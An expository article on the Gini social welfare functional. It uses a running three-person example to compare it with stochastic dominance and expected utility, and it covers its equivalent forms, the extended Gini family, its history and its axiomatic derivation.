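# The Gini Social Welfare Functional: Ranking Distributions by Mean and Inequality

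## Outcome distributions and the main ways to rank them

The Gini social welfare functional is a formula for comparing distributions of income or any other numerical outcome, such as years of life. A functional is a function whose input is a whole distribution. The Gini functional scores a distribution by multiplying its mean by one minus its Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. Economists also rank distributions by stochastic dominance and by expected utility, and the formula is easiest to understand when compared with those methods.

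### Distributions and anonymity

Governments choose taxes, benefits and health programmes, and each choice leaves people with some set of outcomes. To rank policies by the distributions they produce is to compare these sets of outcomes and ignore everything else about the policies. Take a society of three people with two policies open to it. The first would leave them with incomes A and the second with incomes B:

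A = (10, 52, 58)  B = (20, 30, 70)

Both add up to 120, so each has a mean of 40, and an observer who cares only about the mean is indifferent between them.

The lists run from the worst off to the best off and don't record who has which outcome. The person who has 10 under the first policy might have 70 under the second, but this makes no difference to the ranking. Economists call this assumption anonymity. Davidson (2006), in *Stochastic Dominance*, illustrates it with a rich man and a poor man who trade all their possessions, which should leave social welfare unchanged. The assumption is appealing because it is impartial, but it ignores how people came to have what they have. If the rich man earned his possessions and the poor man stole them, the distribution is still the same before and after the theft.

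Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, point out that comparing distributions in this way also means treating a population as equivalent to any replication of it. A therefore ranks equally with the six-person society (10, 10, 52, 52, 58, 58), because only population shares count.

### Describing a distribution

The distribution function F gives, for each level x, the share of the population whose outcome is x or less. For A, F(x) is 0 below 10, then 1/3 until 52, then 2/3 until 58, and 1 from there on. The quantile function Q holds the same information read the other way. It takes a rank p, from 0 for the worst off to 1 for the best off, and returns the outcome of the person at that rank. In A that is 10 for the bottom third of ranks, 52 for the middle third and 58 for the top third. (Where F jumps, the usual convention takes Q(p) to be the lowest x at which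 F(x) reaches p.) The mean μ is the area under Q:

$$\mu = \int_0^1 Q(p)\,dp$$

Max Lorenz, who was then finishing a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin, published the best-known picture of inequality in 1905. The Lorenz curve plots, for each p, the share of all income that goes to the poorest share p of the population. Kleiber (2005), in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*, writes it with the quantile function:

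$$L(p) = \frac{1}{\mu}\int_0^p Q(t)\,dt$$

The Lorenz curve requires non-negative outcomes and a positive mean. It starts at 0, ends at 1 and never gets flatter, because each further person is at least as well off as the one before. Under perfect equality it is a straight diagonal. In A, the poorest third has 10 of the 120, or 8.3%, and the poorest two thirds have 62, or 51.7%. In B, these shares are 16.7% and 41.7%.

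Only shares enter the Lorenz curve. If everyone's income halves, the curve stays where it was, and a society of equals in destitution has the same diagonal as a society of equals in comfort. The generalized Lorenz curve puts the level back by multiplying by the mean:

$$GL(p) = \mu L(p) = \int_0^p Q(t)\,dt$$

The height of the generalized Lorenz curve at p is the total income of the poorest share p of people, divided by the number of people in the whole population. The World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example in which mean income is 25,000 rupees and the poorest fifth receives 3% of total income. The curve's height at p = 0.2 is therefore 750 rupees. The average income within that fifth is 3,750 rupees, five times as much, because the curve divides the fifth's income by the whole population.

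A single number for dispersion is the mean difference, Δ. Draw a person at random, note the outcome, put the person back and draw again. Δ is the average absolute gap between the two outcomes, which for n people is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|$$

With three people there are nine equally likely pairs of draws. Three of these pairs contain the same person twice, so their gap is 0. In A, the other six pairs have gaps of 42, 48 and 6, each occurring twice, so the mean gap Δ is 192/9, about 21.3. In B, the gaps are 10, 50 and 40, again each occurring twice, so Δ is 200/9, about 22.2.

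The Gini coefficient G, which bears the name of the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, is the mean difference divided by twice the mean. It also equals twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal:

$$G = \frac{\Delta}{2\mu} = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(p)\,dp$$

That comes to about 0.267 for A and 0.278 for B. A is slightly more equal by this index, though other inequality indices rank B as more equal.

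### Dominance

One distribution first-order dominates another if it has at least as high an outcome at every rank, and a higher one at some. Its Q curve is then nowhere below the other's, and its F curve is nowhere above. Davidson admits that the condition on F often looks the wrong way round, but explains that wherever one draws the poverty line, the dominating distribution has no larger a share of people at or below it.

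Because of anonymity, first-order dominance does not require everyone to gain. Suppose a policy moves one person from 20 to 35 and another from 30 to 25. The new distribution (25, 35) dominates the old one (20, 30), even though the second person is worse off.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition, which compares running totals from the bottom. One distribution second-order dominates another if it gives at least as much in total to the poorest share p, per head of the whole population, for every p, and more for some. Its generalized Lorenz curve is then nowhere lower and somewhere higher. The same condition in terms of F is that the area under F up to any level z is no larger than the other distribution's, and smaller at some z:

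$$\int_0^z F_1(x)\,dx \le \int_0^z F_2(x)\,dx \quad \text{for every } z$$

Davidson shows that this area is the average poverty gap, which is the average amount by which people fall short of a poverty line at z, counting those above the line as zero. So if one distribution second-order dominates another, its average poverty gap is no larger at any poverty line.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the reverse does not hold. A Pigou–Dalton transfer moves income from a richer to a poorer person without reversing their order. For example, transferring 10 from the richest person in B to the poorest gives (30, 30, 60). This distribution second-order dominates B but does not first-order dominate it, because the top outcome has fallen from 70 to 60.

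For finite populations of the same size with equal means there is a tight connection, which Gajdos and Weymark trace to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities* of 1934. One distribution's Lorenz curve lies nowhere below another's exactly when a finite number of Pigou–Dalton transfers leads from the second distribution to the first. (Their definition lets a transfer go as far as two people trading places, which under anonymity adds nothing new.)

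Not everyone accepts that all such transfers are improvements. A transfer from the richest person to the second richest fits the definition, but Creedy (2021) notes in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* that some judges may not find it equalising, because it widens the gap between the top two and the rest.

### Expected utility

The expected-utility ranking starts from a function u that turns each outcome into a value. The score of a distribution is the average of u(x) over the population, and a higher average is better:

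$$\int u(x)\,dF(x), \quad \text{or for } n \text{ people} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(x_i)$$

Welfare economists also call this additive or Atkinson-type welfare. An increasing u means more is better. A concave u means an extra unit adds less the more a person already has, so a Pigou–Dalton transfer never lowers the average of u. The function need not be anyone's actual utility. Creedy treats the score as an independent judge's evaluation, and so finds the usual term "social welfare" somewhat misleading.

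Any one u gives a complete ranking, at least where the averages are finite. The trouble is that reasonable people can choose different ones. Dominance picks out the comparisons in which their choice makes no difference, by two standard equivalences:

- One distribution first-order dominates another exactly when every increasing u gives it a higher average.
- One distribution second-order dominates another exactly when every increasing concave u gives it at least as high an average, and every strictly concave one gives it a higher average.

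*(U,V)-ordering and a duality theorem for risk aversion and Lorenz-type orderings* (Giovagnoli and Wynn, 2018) gives both results in a weak form, with "at least as high" throughout.

### A lottery for one person and a distribution across many

The phrase "expected utility" comes from the theory of choice under risk. A lottery that pays one person 10, 52 or 58, each with probability one third, has the same distribution function as A, so its expected utility equals the average of u over the three people in A. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, built on this similarity. In the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz asked when one random variable is riskier than another. Gajdos and Weymark show that, for distributions with equal means, the criteria in the two articles are mathematically equivalent. A concave u represents aversion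 to inequality when applied to incomes across people and aversion to risk when applied to the outcomes of a lottery. Reversing a Pigou–Dalton transfer produces what Rothschild and Stiglitz called a mean-preserving spread, which moves weight from the centre of a distribution to its tails without changing the mean.

So theorems carry over from one subject to the other, but moral judgements don't. One reason is that u describes an agent's own preferences in the case of risk and a social planner's in the case of incomes, as Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) observe in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*. Another is that the lottery pays out only one of its three prizes, while the three incomes in the population all exist at once and belong to different people.

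Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argue that it matters whether a possible gain and a possible loss fall to the same person or to different people. In their example, two children, Albert and Bob, have equally impaired sight. If a stranger does not intervene, Albert has an even chance of gaining full sight and an even chance of a loss no larger than that gain, while nothing changes for Bob. If the possible gain is worth the risk to Albert, the stranger can tell him that not intervening was the best choice for him. In a second case, the possible gain goes to Bob and the possible loss stays with Albert. Total expected utility is unchanged, but Albert now bears a risk with no prospect of benefit, and he ends up worse off than Bob whatever happens. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that for some sizes of loss, the stranger may allow the first gamble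 but should prevent the second.

A utilitarian can deny this and hold that distributions with equal totals should be ranked equally. A shared formula cannot settle this moral disagreement. The disagreement also affects which axioms to accept, particularly the independence axiom, which constrains how rankings behave when distributions are mixed. An argument that makes independence compelling for one person's lotteries may be weaker for a population.

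### Why dominance leaves A and B unranked

The two three-person distributions show how easily dominance can fail to rank a pair. The running totals in the table are the heights of the generalized Lorenz curves at p = 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in A | 10 | 52 | 58 |
| Outcome in B | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Running total in A, per head of the population | 3.3 | 20.7 | 40 |
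| Running total in B, per head of the population | 6.7 | 16.7 | 40 |

Neither distribution first-order dominates the other, because outcomes are higher in B at the bottom and the top but higher in A in the middle. Neither second-order dominates the other either, because the running total is higher in B for the poorest third but higher in A for the poorest two thirds, with the curves crossing at about p = 0.48. The same reversal appears in the average poverty gap, which is 5.0 in A and 1.7 in B with a poverty line of 25, but 13.3 in A and 16.7 in B with a line of 50.

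The second equivalence therefore implies that some increasing concave functions rank A higher and others rank B higher. With u(x) = √x, B scores 6.11 and A scores 6.00. With u(x) = x − x²/200, which is increasing for outcomes below 100, A scores 29.72 and B scores 29.67.

Turning B into A in two steps shows the source of the conflict. The first step moves 12 from the richest person to the middle one, which is a Pigou–Dalton transfer and gives (20, 42, 58). The second moves 10 from the poorest person to the middle one, which is the opposite of a Pigou–Dalton transfer and gives (10, 52, 58). Anyone who approves of Pigou–Dalton transfers will like the first step and dislike the second, and dominance provides no way to weigh one against the other.

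According to Creedy, Lorenz curves cross more often than not in practice. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, which leaves many pairs unranked. Ranking A against B requires deciding how much the gain from the first step counts against the harm from the second. Each choice of u settles this, and so does Gini welfare, which uses weights that depend on people's ranks.

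## What the Gini social welfare functional is

Gini welfare, W, is the mean of a distribution minus half its mean difference:

$$W = \mu - \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

A has a mean of 40 and a mean difference of 21.33, so its W is 40 − 10.67 = 29.33. B has the same mean and a mean difference of 22.22, so its W is 40 − 11.11 = 28.89. Gini welfare therefore ranks A slightly above B.

The half is there because W counts each gap only for the person with less. In A, the poorest person is 42 short of the middle person and 48 short of the richest. Averaged over all three people, with a shortfall of 0 from oneself, that is 30. The middle person's average shortfall is 2 and the richest person's is 0. The average of 30, 2 and 0 is 10.67, which is Δ/2. In 1973, the economist Amartya Sen interpreted these shortfalls psychologically. In any pair, the person with less suffers some "depression" on seeing the other's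 income, in proportion to the gap. Stark's *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient* (2025) starts from this interpretation. The formula doesn't depend on it, and also applies to outcomes that nobody compares.

### Four equivalent forms

**The mean times one minus the Gini coefficient.** Since G = Δ/(2μ), half the mean difference equals μG, and so

$$W = \mu - \mu G = \mu(1 - G)$$

This form separates the mean from inequality. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) uses it to split a policy's effect on Gini welfare into a mean effect and an inequality effect. Suppose a policy raises mean income from 40 to 44 and the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.30. If inequality stayed the same, the higher mean would raise W by 3, from 30 to 33. The rise in inequality then lowers W by 2.2, to 30.8.

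**The smaller of two outcomes.** Draw two people at random, with replacement, and call their outcomes X and Y. The gap between two numbers is their sum minus twice the smaller one:

$$|X - Y| = X + Y - 2\min(X, Y)$$

Averaging both sides over all draws gives Δ = 2μ − 2E[min(X, Y)], where E stands for the average. Rearranging,

$$E[\min(X, Y)] = \mu - \frac{\Delta}{2} = W$$

The smaller outcome is 10 in five of the nine equally likely pairs in A, 52 in three and 58 in one. The nine smaller outcomes add up to 264, so their average is 264/9, or 29.33. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this average the Sen mean.

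The Gini social welfare functional is probably easiest to explain to someone unfamiliar with inequality indices as the average of the smaller of two randomly drawn outcomes. *The Gini Index and Measures of Inequality* (Farris, 2010) applies this form to American family incomes in 2006, when the mean was about $66,570 and the Gini coefficient about 0.47. If one picks two families at random, the poorer one's income is on average 53% of the mean, or roughly $35,300.

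**The area under (1 − F)².** The smaller of two draws exceeds x only if both draws do, which has probability (1 − F(x))². For a quantity that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding each level. So for non-negative outcomes

$$W = \int_0^\infty (1 - F(x))^2\,dx$$

The mean is the same integral without the square. In A, everyone has the first 10 units of income, two thirds of people have the next 42, and one third have the last 6. The mean weights these three layers by 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 10 + 28 + 2 = 40. Gini welfare weights them by 1, 4/9 and 1/9, which gives 10 + 18.67 + 0.67 = 29.33. Because of the square, W heavily discounts income that only a few people have. For example, a layer that reaches a tenth of the population counts for a tenth of its height in the mean and a hundredth in W.

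**A weighted average by rank.** The Gini coefficient is one minus twice the area under the Lorenz curve. Multiplying 1 − G by μ therefore makes W twice the area under the generalized Lorenz curve:

$$W = 2\int_0^1 GL(p)\,dp = 2\int_0^1\!\int_0^p Q(t)\,dt\,dp$$

The person at rank t is part of the running total at every p from t up to 1, a stretch of length 1 − t. Adding up person by person instead of total by total gives

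$$W = \int_0^1 2(1 - p)\,Q(p)\,dp$$

Greselin, Pellegrino and Vernizzi (2020), in *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index*, reach the same result through integration by parts. The weight 2(1 − p) falls linearly from 2 for the worst off to 1 at the median and 0 at the top, and it averages 1. An extra dollar for someone at the tenth percentile has a weight of 1.8, nine times the 0.2 at the ninetieth.

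This last form makes Gini welfare a case of rank-dependent welfare. The weights depend only on rank, so they are the same whether the person at the ninetieth percentile has twice as much as the person at the tenth or a thousand times as much. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) objects that the Gini coefficient is too insensitive to extreme outcomes. Its example is a Pareto distribution, a common model of large fortunes, with an exponent of 1.5. The variance is infinite, yet the Gini coefficient is 0.5, the same as for any exponential distribution, whose upper tail is far thinner. If both distributions have a mean of 40, both have a Gini welfare of 20. About 28% of people in the exponential distribution have less than 13.3, while nobody in the Pareto distribution does. In Gini welfare, the Pareto distribution's higher minimum exactly offsets its enormous top incomes.

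### Weights for a finite population

With n people, the weights come from counting pairs. The i-th poorest person has the smaller outcome in the one pair that matches them with themselves, and in two pairs with each of the n − i people above them, because either person can come first. (If two people tie, it makes no difference which of them counts as poorer.) There are n² pairs in all, so the weight of the i-th poorest is

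$$\frac{2(n - i) + 1}{n^2}$$

The weights are 3/4 and 1/4 for two people, and 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three. Aristondo, García-Lapresta and colleagues (2013), in *Classical inequality indices, welfare and illfare functions, and the dual decomposition*, write the same weights as (2i − 1)/n² because they number people from the richest down.

| | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
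| Weight | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | |
| A | 10 | 52 | 58 | 264/9 = 29.33 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 70 | 260/9 = 28.89 |

These weights determine which of the two conflicting transfers that turn B into A has the larger effect on W. People next to each other in rank always differ in weight by 2/n², which is 2/9 here. Moving 12 from the richest person to the middle one therefore raises W by 12 × 2/9, or 2.67. Moving 10 from the poorest person to the middle one lowers it by 10 × 2/9, or 2.22. W is 0.44 higher for A than for B only because the first transfer is larger.

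Many people would not weigh the two steps equally, because the second takes half of what the poorest person has, while the first takes about a sixth of what the richest has. Aristondo and colleagues describe it as a drawback of the Gini index that the effect of a transfer depends on how many ranks apart the two people are, regardless of whether they are near the bottom or the top.

Stark objects that any increase in the top income raises W, because the richest person's weight is small but positive. If the richest person in A gets one more unit, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.267 to 0.270, but W still rises by 1/9. He thinks a welfare function that penalises inequality should harshly penalise a large gain at the top. He proposes a welfare function with adjustable weights on total income and income-based stress. With two people, a rise in the top income then lowers welfare if stress has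 more than two thirds of the weight.

Whether this is a flaw depends on whether a society can become worse when one person gains and nobody else loses. Someone who thinks relative position matters in itself may say it can. Anyone who disagrees has a reason to keep the weight on Δ at one half, since in large populations any heavier weight can lower the score after such a gain.

### Representative income and units

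If everyone has the same amount c, the mean difference is 0 and W equals c. So W is a representative income. By this criterion, a society in which each of three people had 29.33 would be as good as A. Its total income would be 88, compared with 120 in A. The difference of 32 is 26.7% of A's total, which is A's Gini coefficient. G is therefore the share of total income that a society could give up without losing Gini welfare if it divided the rest equally.

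W has the same units as the outcome, such as dollars a year or years of life. Doubling every outcome doubles W, and adding 5 to every outcome adds 5 to W. An average of utilities has to be converted back into those units. With u(x) = √x, A scored 6.00 and B 6.11, and squaring these averages gives incomes of about 36.0 for A and 37.3 for B. Inequality in A therefore lowers welfare by the equivalent of 4.0 per person under the square-root criterion, and by 10.7 under Gini welfare. Gini welfare penalises A's inequality much more heavily, even though it ranks A first and the square-root criterion ranks B first.

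A representative income need not be close to anyone's actual income. In A it is 29.33, although the median is 52 and no one has an income between 10 and 52. This figure reflects a judgement about how to weigh gains at one rank against losses at another.

### Drawing pairs without replacement

Excluding the n pairs that match a person with themselves multiplies the mean difference, and with it the Gini coefficient, by n/(n − 1). *Axioms and Intuitions about Societal Inequality* (Bowles and Carlin, 2023) gives the example of three people with wealth of 10, 4 and 3, for whom the Gini coefficient is 0.275 with self-comparisons and 0.412 without them.

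The change matters more for welfare than it may seem. The average smaller outcome of two different people is 24 in A and 23.33 in B, so A still ranks first. But the weights are now 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the richest person no longer counts at all. Rankings can change as a result. Compare A with (9, 52, 64), which has a higher mean. Its Gini welfare is 29.44, slightly above A's 29.33. Without replacement it scores 23.33, below A's 24. (For the Gini coefficient itself this cannot happen: within a population of fixed size, the two versions always rank distributions the same way.)

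The version without replacement also depends on population size. Combining two copies of A raises the score from 24 to 27.2, although every population share stays the same. This version is therefore not a function of F, so it cannot be a functional in the sense used here.

Ray (2021), in *Notes on "Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)"*, rejects the version of the Gini coefficient without replacement because, when one person has all the income, it assigns the same inequality to a society of two as to a society of a million. Bowles and Carlin reply that inequality is a relationship between people, so comparing a person with themselves makes no sense. They consider societies in which half the people share all the wealth equally. With two people, the only possible pair is unequal. With four people, two thirds of possible pairs are unequal, and with six, three fifths. They think it reasonable for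 a measure of inequality as people experience it to fall with the share of unequal pairs.

Their argument is about what it is like to live in a society of a given size. Ranking distributions by population shares alone ignores size, so drawing with replacement is the consistent choice here. In a country of a million people, the versions with and without replacement are practically identical.

### Zero and negative outcomes

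The Gini coefficient divides by the mean, which causes problems when outcomes can be negative, as net wealth is when people owe more than they own. The distribution (−30, 10, 50) has a mean of 10 and a mean difference of 35.6, so its Gini coefficient is 1.78, which can't be interpreted as a share. For (−20, 0, 20), the mean is 0 and the coefficient is undefined.

The original formula μ − Δ/2 has no such trouble. It gives −7.8 for the first distribution and −8.9 for the second, and these are still the average smaller outcomes of two draws. The rank-weighted form works too. The integral of (1 − F)² needs a correction for the part below zero:

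$$W = \int_0^\infty (1 - F(x))^2\,dx - \int_{-\infty}^0 \left[1 - (1 - F(x))^2\right]dx$$

*Beware the Gini Index!* mentions repairing the coefficient by dividing by the mean of the absolute values instead of the mean. For (−30, 10, 50), this gives a sensible-looking 0.59. But the mean times one minus the repaired coefficient no longer equals Gini welfare. In this example it is 4.1, while W is −7.8. When negative outcomes are possible, it is safer to compute W directly, without G.

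Zeros cause no difficulty as long as the mean is positive. If everyone has 0, G is 0/0 while W is simply 0.

### The extended Gini family

Replacing the square in the integral with another power ν gives the extended Gini family. For non-negative outcomes,

$$W_\nu = \int_0^\infty (1 - F(x))^\nu\,dx = \int_0^1 \nu(1 - p)^{\nu - 1} Q(p)\,dp$$

With ν = 1, everyone has equal weight and W is the mean. With ν = 2, W is Gini welfare. When ν is a whole number, W is the expected lowest outcome among ν people drawn at random, by the same reasoning as for two draws. As ν increases, more of the weight goes to the people with the lowest outcomes, and W approaches the outcome of the worst-off person.

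Authors number the family differently. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, use a parameter k equal to ν + 1, so Gini welfare is k = 3. Greselin and colleagues use k for ν − 1, so Gini welfare is k = 1. "k = 2" can therefore refer to either the mean or a criterion more averse to inequality than Gini welfare. The safest way to identify Gini welfare is by its weights, 2(1 − p).

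| | ν | k when k = ν + 1 | k when k = ν − 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Gini welfare | 2 | 3 | 1 | 29.33 | 28.89 |
| Lowest of three draws | 3 | 4 | 2 | 22.67 | 24.44 |

At ν = 3 the ranking reverses, because the poorest person now has 19/27 of the weight, and B gives that person twice as much. The switch happens at about ν = 2.24, so someone who puts only slightly more weight on the worst off than Gini welfare does would choose B.

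Some rank-dependent criteria outside the family also favor B. The welfare function that goes with the Bonferroni index averages the income of the poorest person, the mean income of the poorest two, and so on up to the mean of the whole population. It gives 27 for A and 28.33 for B. The case for A therefore depends on the exact weights of Gini welfare, not just on a general preference for helping people at lower ranks.

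### Origins

Corrado Gini's book *Variabilità e mutabilità* (1912) was about statistical dispersion, not welfare. Stark notes that the index in it had no connection with measuring inequality. In *The origins of the Gini index*, Ceriani and Verme (2012) found 13 formulations of the index in the book, none of them widely known today.

*The Gini coefficient* (Pellegrino 2024) traces the modern formula through two further steps. In 1914 Gini proposed a "concentration ratio", the mean difference without replacement divided by twice the mean, which reaches 1 when one person has everything. In 1915 Gaetano Pietra worked out the exact relationship with the Lorenz curve. That relationship requires drawing with replacement, and it gave the coefficient that most economists now use. Its maximum in a population of n is (n − 1)/n, or one half for two people.

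Economists began to attach a welfare function to the Gini coefficient in the early 1970s, after Atkinson had asked what judgements lie behind measures of inequality. Sheshinski (1972) did so in *Relation between a social welfare function and the gini index*, a three-page note in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Sen proposed μ(1 − G) in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) and again in *Real National Income* (1976). He valued it as a practical indicator that adjusts mean income downward for inequality. Kitagawa and Tetenov cite Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson (1978) and John Weymark (1981) for the standard Gini welfare function, and Donaldson and Weymark (1980, 1983) for the extended family.

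## The axioms that lead to Gini welfare

Sheshinski and Sen started from the Gini coefficient and attached a welfare function to it. An axiomatic derivation instead starts with conditions on how a policymaker ranks distributions, then finds the formulas that meet all of them. Many formulas meet the early conditions, but a later condition on small transfers leaves only rules of the form μ − λΔ. The dispersion weight λ requires a separate assumption.

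### Order, continuity, anonymity and monotonicity

*Les fondements axiomatiques de la mesure normative des inégalités* (Gajdos, 2001), a French-language review of the field, begins with four axioms. The first is that the policymaker can rank any two distributions, and does so transitively. Dominance violates this axiom because it leaves A and B unranked. Sen pointed out that a complete ranking may not exist.

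The second axiom, continuity, prevents a strict preference from flipping after an arbitrarily small change. Suppose a policymaker compares the worst-off people first and considers the next-worst-off only if they tie. This policymaker ranks (10, 11, 11) below A, but ranks it above A if its poorest person gains a thousandth of a unit. Continuity excludes such rules. Gérard Debreu proved in 1959 that any ranking with these first two properties has a continuous numerical score.

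Anonymity requires the score to be symmetric in people's incomes. Gajdos defends it as the view of someone behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who judges a society without regard to their own identity. Monotonicity requires a distribution to count as better whenever someone gains and nobody loses, even if the only change is that the top income doubles. A policymaker who looks only at the poorest person violates this axiom, and Stark's complaint about top incomes is an objection to it.

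With anonymity, monotonicity means that the ranking respects first-order dominance. The four axioms imply little else. The average of any continuous, increasing u satisfies them, and so do Gini welfare and the Bonferroni welfare function.

### Common changes that leave ranks intact

The next axiom is the one that makes people's weights depend on rank alone. Take two distributions, each in order from worst off to best off, and add the same list of amounts to both. If the amounts also run from smallest to largest, everyone keeps their rank. The axiom requires the ranking of the two distributions to survive:

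$$X \succeq Y \iff X + Z \succeq Y + Z \quad \text{when } X, Y \text{ and } Z \text{ are all in ascending order}$$

Economists call this comonotone additivity, because "comonotone" lists put people in the same order. A policymaker who prefers A to B must therefore prefer (10, 52, 88) to (20, 30, 100), where the richest person in each society has 30 more. The average of square roots violates the axiom. It ranks B above A, but ranks A above B if everyone in both societies has 1,000 more.

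John Weymark showed in 1981 what form the axiom forces. A short argument uses representative income, R. Since X is as good as everyone having R(X), adding Y to both shows that X + Y is as good as Y with R(X) added to every income. Y in turn is as good as everyone having R(Y). Adding R(X) to both of these shows that X + Y is as good as everyone having R(X) + R(Y), so

$$R(X + Y) = R(X) + R(Y)$$

A continuous function with this property is linear. Welfare is then a weighted sum of incomes in which the weight a₁ goes to the poorest person, a₂ to the next, and so on:

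$$W = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_nx_n, \quad x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$$

Monotonicity makes every weight positive. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes no ranking, so they can add up to 1.

The restriction to changes that preserve ranks matters because it allows some rankings to reverse. Gajdos considers giving the first person one more unit in both (0, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 1), which produces (1, 0, 5) and (1, 1, 1). Gini welfare ranks the first distribution higher before the change, at 5/9 against 4/9, and the second higher afterwards, at 1 against 8/9. This reversal seems reasonable, because the extra unit creates complete equality only in the second case. The independence axiom, which rank-dependent welfare gives up, rules out the reversal. Comonotone additivity allows it because the first person moves up in rank in (1, 0, 5).

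Weymark's theorem applies to one population size at a time, and the weights for three people need have nothing to do with those for six. Treating a population as equivalent to its replications links them. The weights then come from a single increasing function f, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. For non-negative outcomes,

$$W = \int_0^\infty f(1 - F(x))\,dx$$

A layer of income that reaches a share q of the population adds f(q) times its height to welfare. Total welfare is mean income if f(q) = q, Gini welfare if f(q) = q², and a member of the extended Gini family if f(q) = q^ν.

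Menahem Yaari arrived at this form through the theory of risk. Expected utility transforms incomes, but Yaari's "dual theory" of 1987 transforms population shares instead. *A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (1988) applies the theory to inequality and derives linear measures from axioms on a policymaker's preferences. Yaari's theory covers distributions with any population shares, but Gajdos notes that the result still depends mainly on comonotone additivity.

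The controversial part of Yaari's proposal was to infer the weights from the tax system. He assumed that the government imposes an equal sacrifice on everyone, meaning that each person's tax multiplied by their weight is the same. Gini weights for three people are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, so taxes of 3, 5 and 15 on the poorest, middle and richest person would imply that the policymaker uses Gini welfare. Actual taxes also reflect lobbying, administrative limits and fear of discouraging work, so the inference is reliable only to the extent that the equal-sacrifice assumption holds.

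### Transfers from richer to poorer

The axioms so far don't require any aversion to inequality, since the weights could all be equal or could rise with rank. Moving a small amount ε from one person to the next poorer person changes W by ε times the difference between their weights. So if every Pigou–Dalton transfer is an improvement, each person must have a smaller weight than the person just below them in rank. This means that f must be convex, with a slope that rises as q rises.

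Economists rarely question the Pigou–Dalton principle, but other people do. Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell surveyed students in several countries about it and published the results in 1992. Gajdos reports that 38% rejected the principle when they read it in words, and 64% when they saw a numerical example. 83% of economics students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who had taken a course on Lorenz curves, supported the verbal version.

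One of Amiel and Cowell's examples explains some of the resistance. Transferring 1 from the middle person to the second poorest in (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) gives (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). This brings those two closer together but leaves the poorest person further behind the second poorest. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, find it surprising that economists have so long treated a smaller gap between two people as a reduction in overall inequality.

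A weaker alternative to the Pigou–Dalton principle holds that inequality clearly falls only if no gap between any two people widens. Rank-dependent welfare can satisfy this condition without satisfying Pigou–Dalton. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the poorest, middle and richest person, any change that narrows every gap and keeps the mean raises welfare, but a transfer from the richest to the middle person lowers it. Expected utility cannot do the same, because Chateauneuf and Moyes show that it needs a concave u to satisfy even the weaker condition, and with a concave u no Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers welfare.

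Gini welfare does require the full principle. It adds up all gaps with equal weight, so shrinking gaps can offset the widening ones. In the example, the poorest person's gap to the second poorest grows by 1, while the poorest person's gap to the middle person shrinks by 1. For each of the two richest people, the gap to the second poorest shrinks by 1 and the gap to the middle person grows by 1. These changes cancel, so the total falls by 2 because the gap between giver and receiver shrinks by 2.

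### Equal steps between neighbours

Falling weights alone do not rank A and B, since Gini welfare favours A and the extended family with ν = 3 favours B. *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off* (Ben Porath and Gilboa, 1994) provides the axiom that separates the Gini from other measures with falling weights. *Measuring Inequalities without Linearity in Envy* (Gajdos, 2002) gives a simpler equivalent version, in which a given small transfer from one person to the person just below them in rank, without changing the order, must improve welfare by the same amount wherever the two people are in the ranking.

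Since the improvement is ε times the difference between neighbouring weights, the weights must fall in equal steps. A then ranks above B, because moving from B to A involves a transfer of 12 that raises welfare and a transfer of only 10 that lowers it. With ν = 3, a unit transferred between the poorest and middle person counts twice as much as one transferred between the middle and richest, so B ranks above A.

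The same accounting of gaps shows why the Gini satisfies the axiom. When a richer person gives ε to a poorer one, the changes in their gaps with anyone above both or below both cancel. For anyone in between, both gaps shrink by ε. The gap between the giver and the receiver shrinks by 2ε. The sum of all gaps therefore falls by 2ε times the difference in rank between giver and receiver, whatever their incomes.

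Gajdos's 2002 article draws out what equal steps mean for f. Each person's weight is the increase in f over an interval of length 1/n, so the step between neighbouring weights is a difference of differences. If this is constant for every population size, and f is smooth enough, f must be quadratic. Together with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, that gives

$$f(q) = (1 - 2\lambda)q + 2\lambda q^2$$

and therefore

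$$W = (1 - 2\lambda)\mu + 2\lambda\left(\mu - \frac{\Delta}{2}\right) = \mu - \lambda\Delta$$

A quadratic f can also be interpreted in terms of groups. Suppose a group's welfare is the income of its worst-off member. Any rank-dependent welfare function is then a weighted sum of the welfares of every possible group in the society, from single individuals to the whole population, though some weights may be negative. Gajdos proves that groups of more than k people all have zero weight exactly when f is a polynomial of degree k or less, so with a quadratic f only individuals and pairs have weight.

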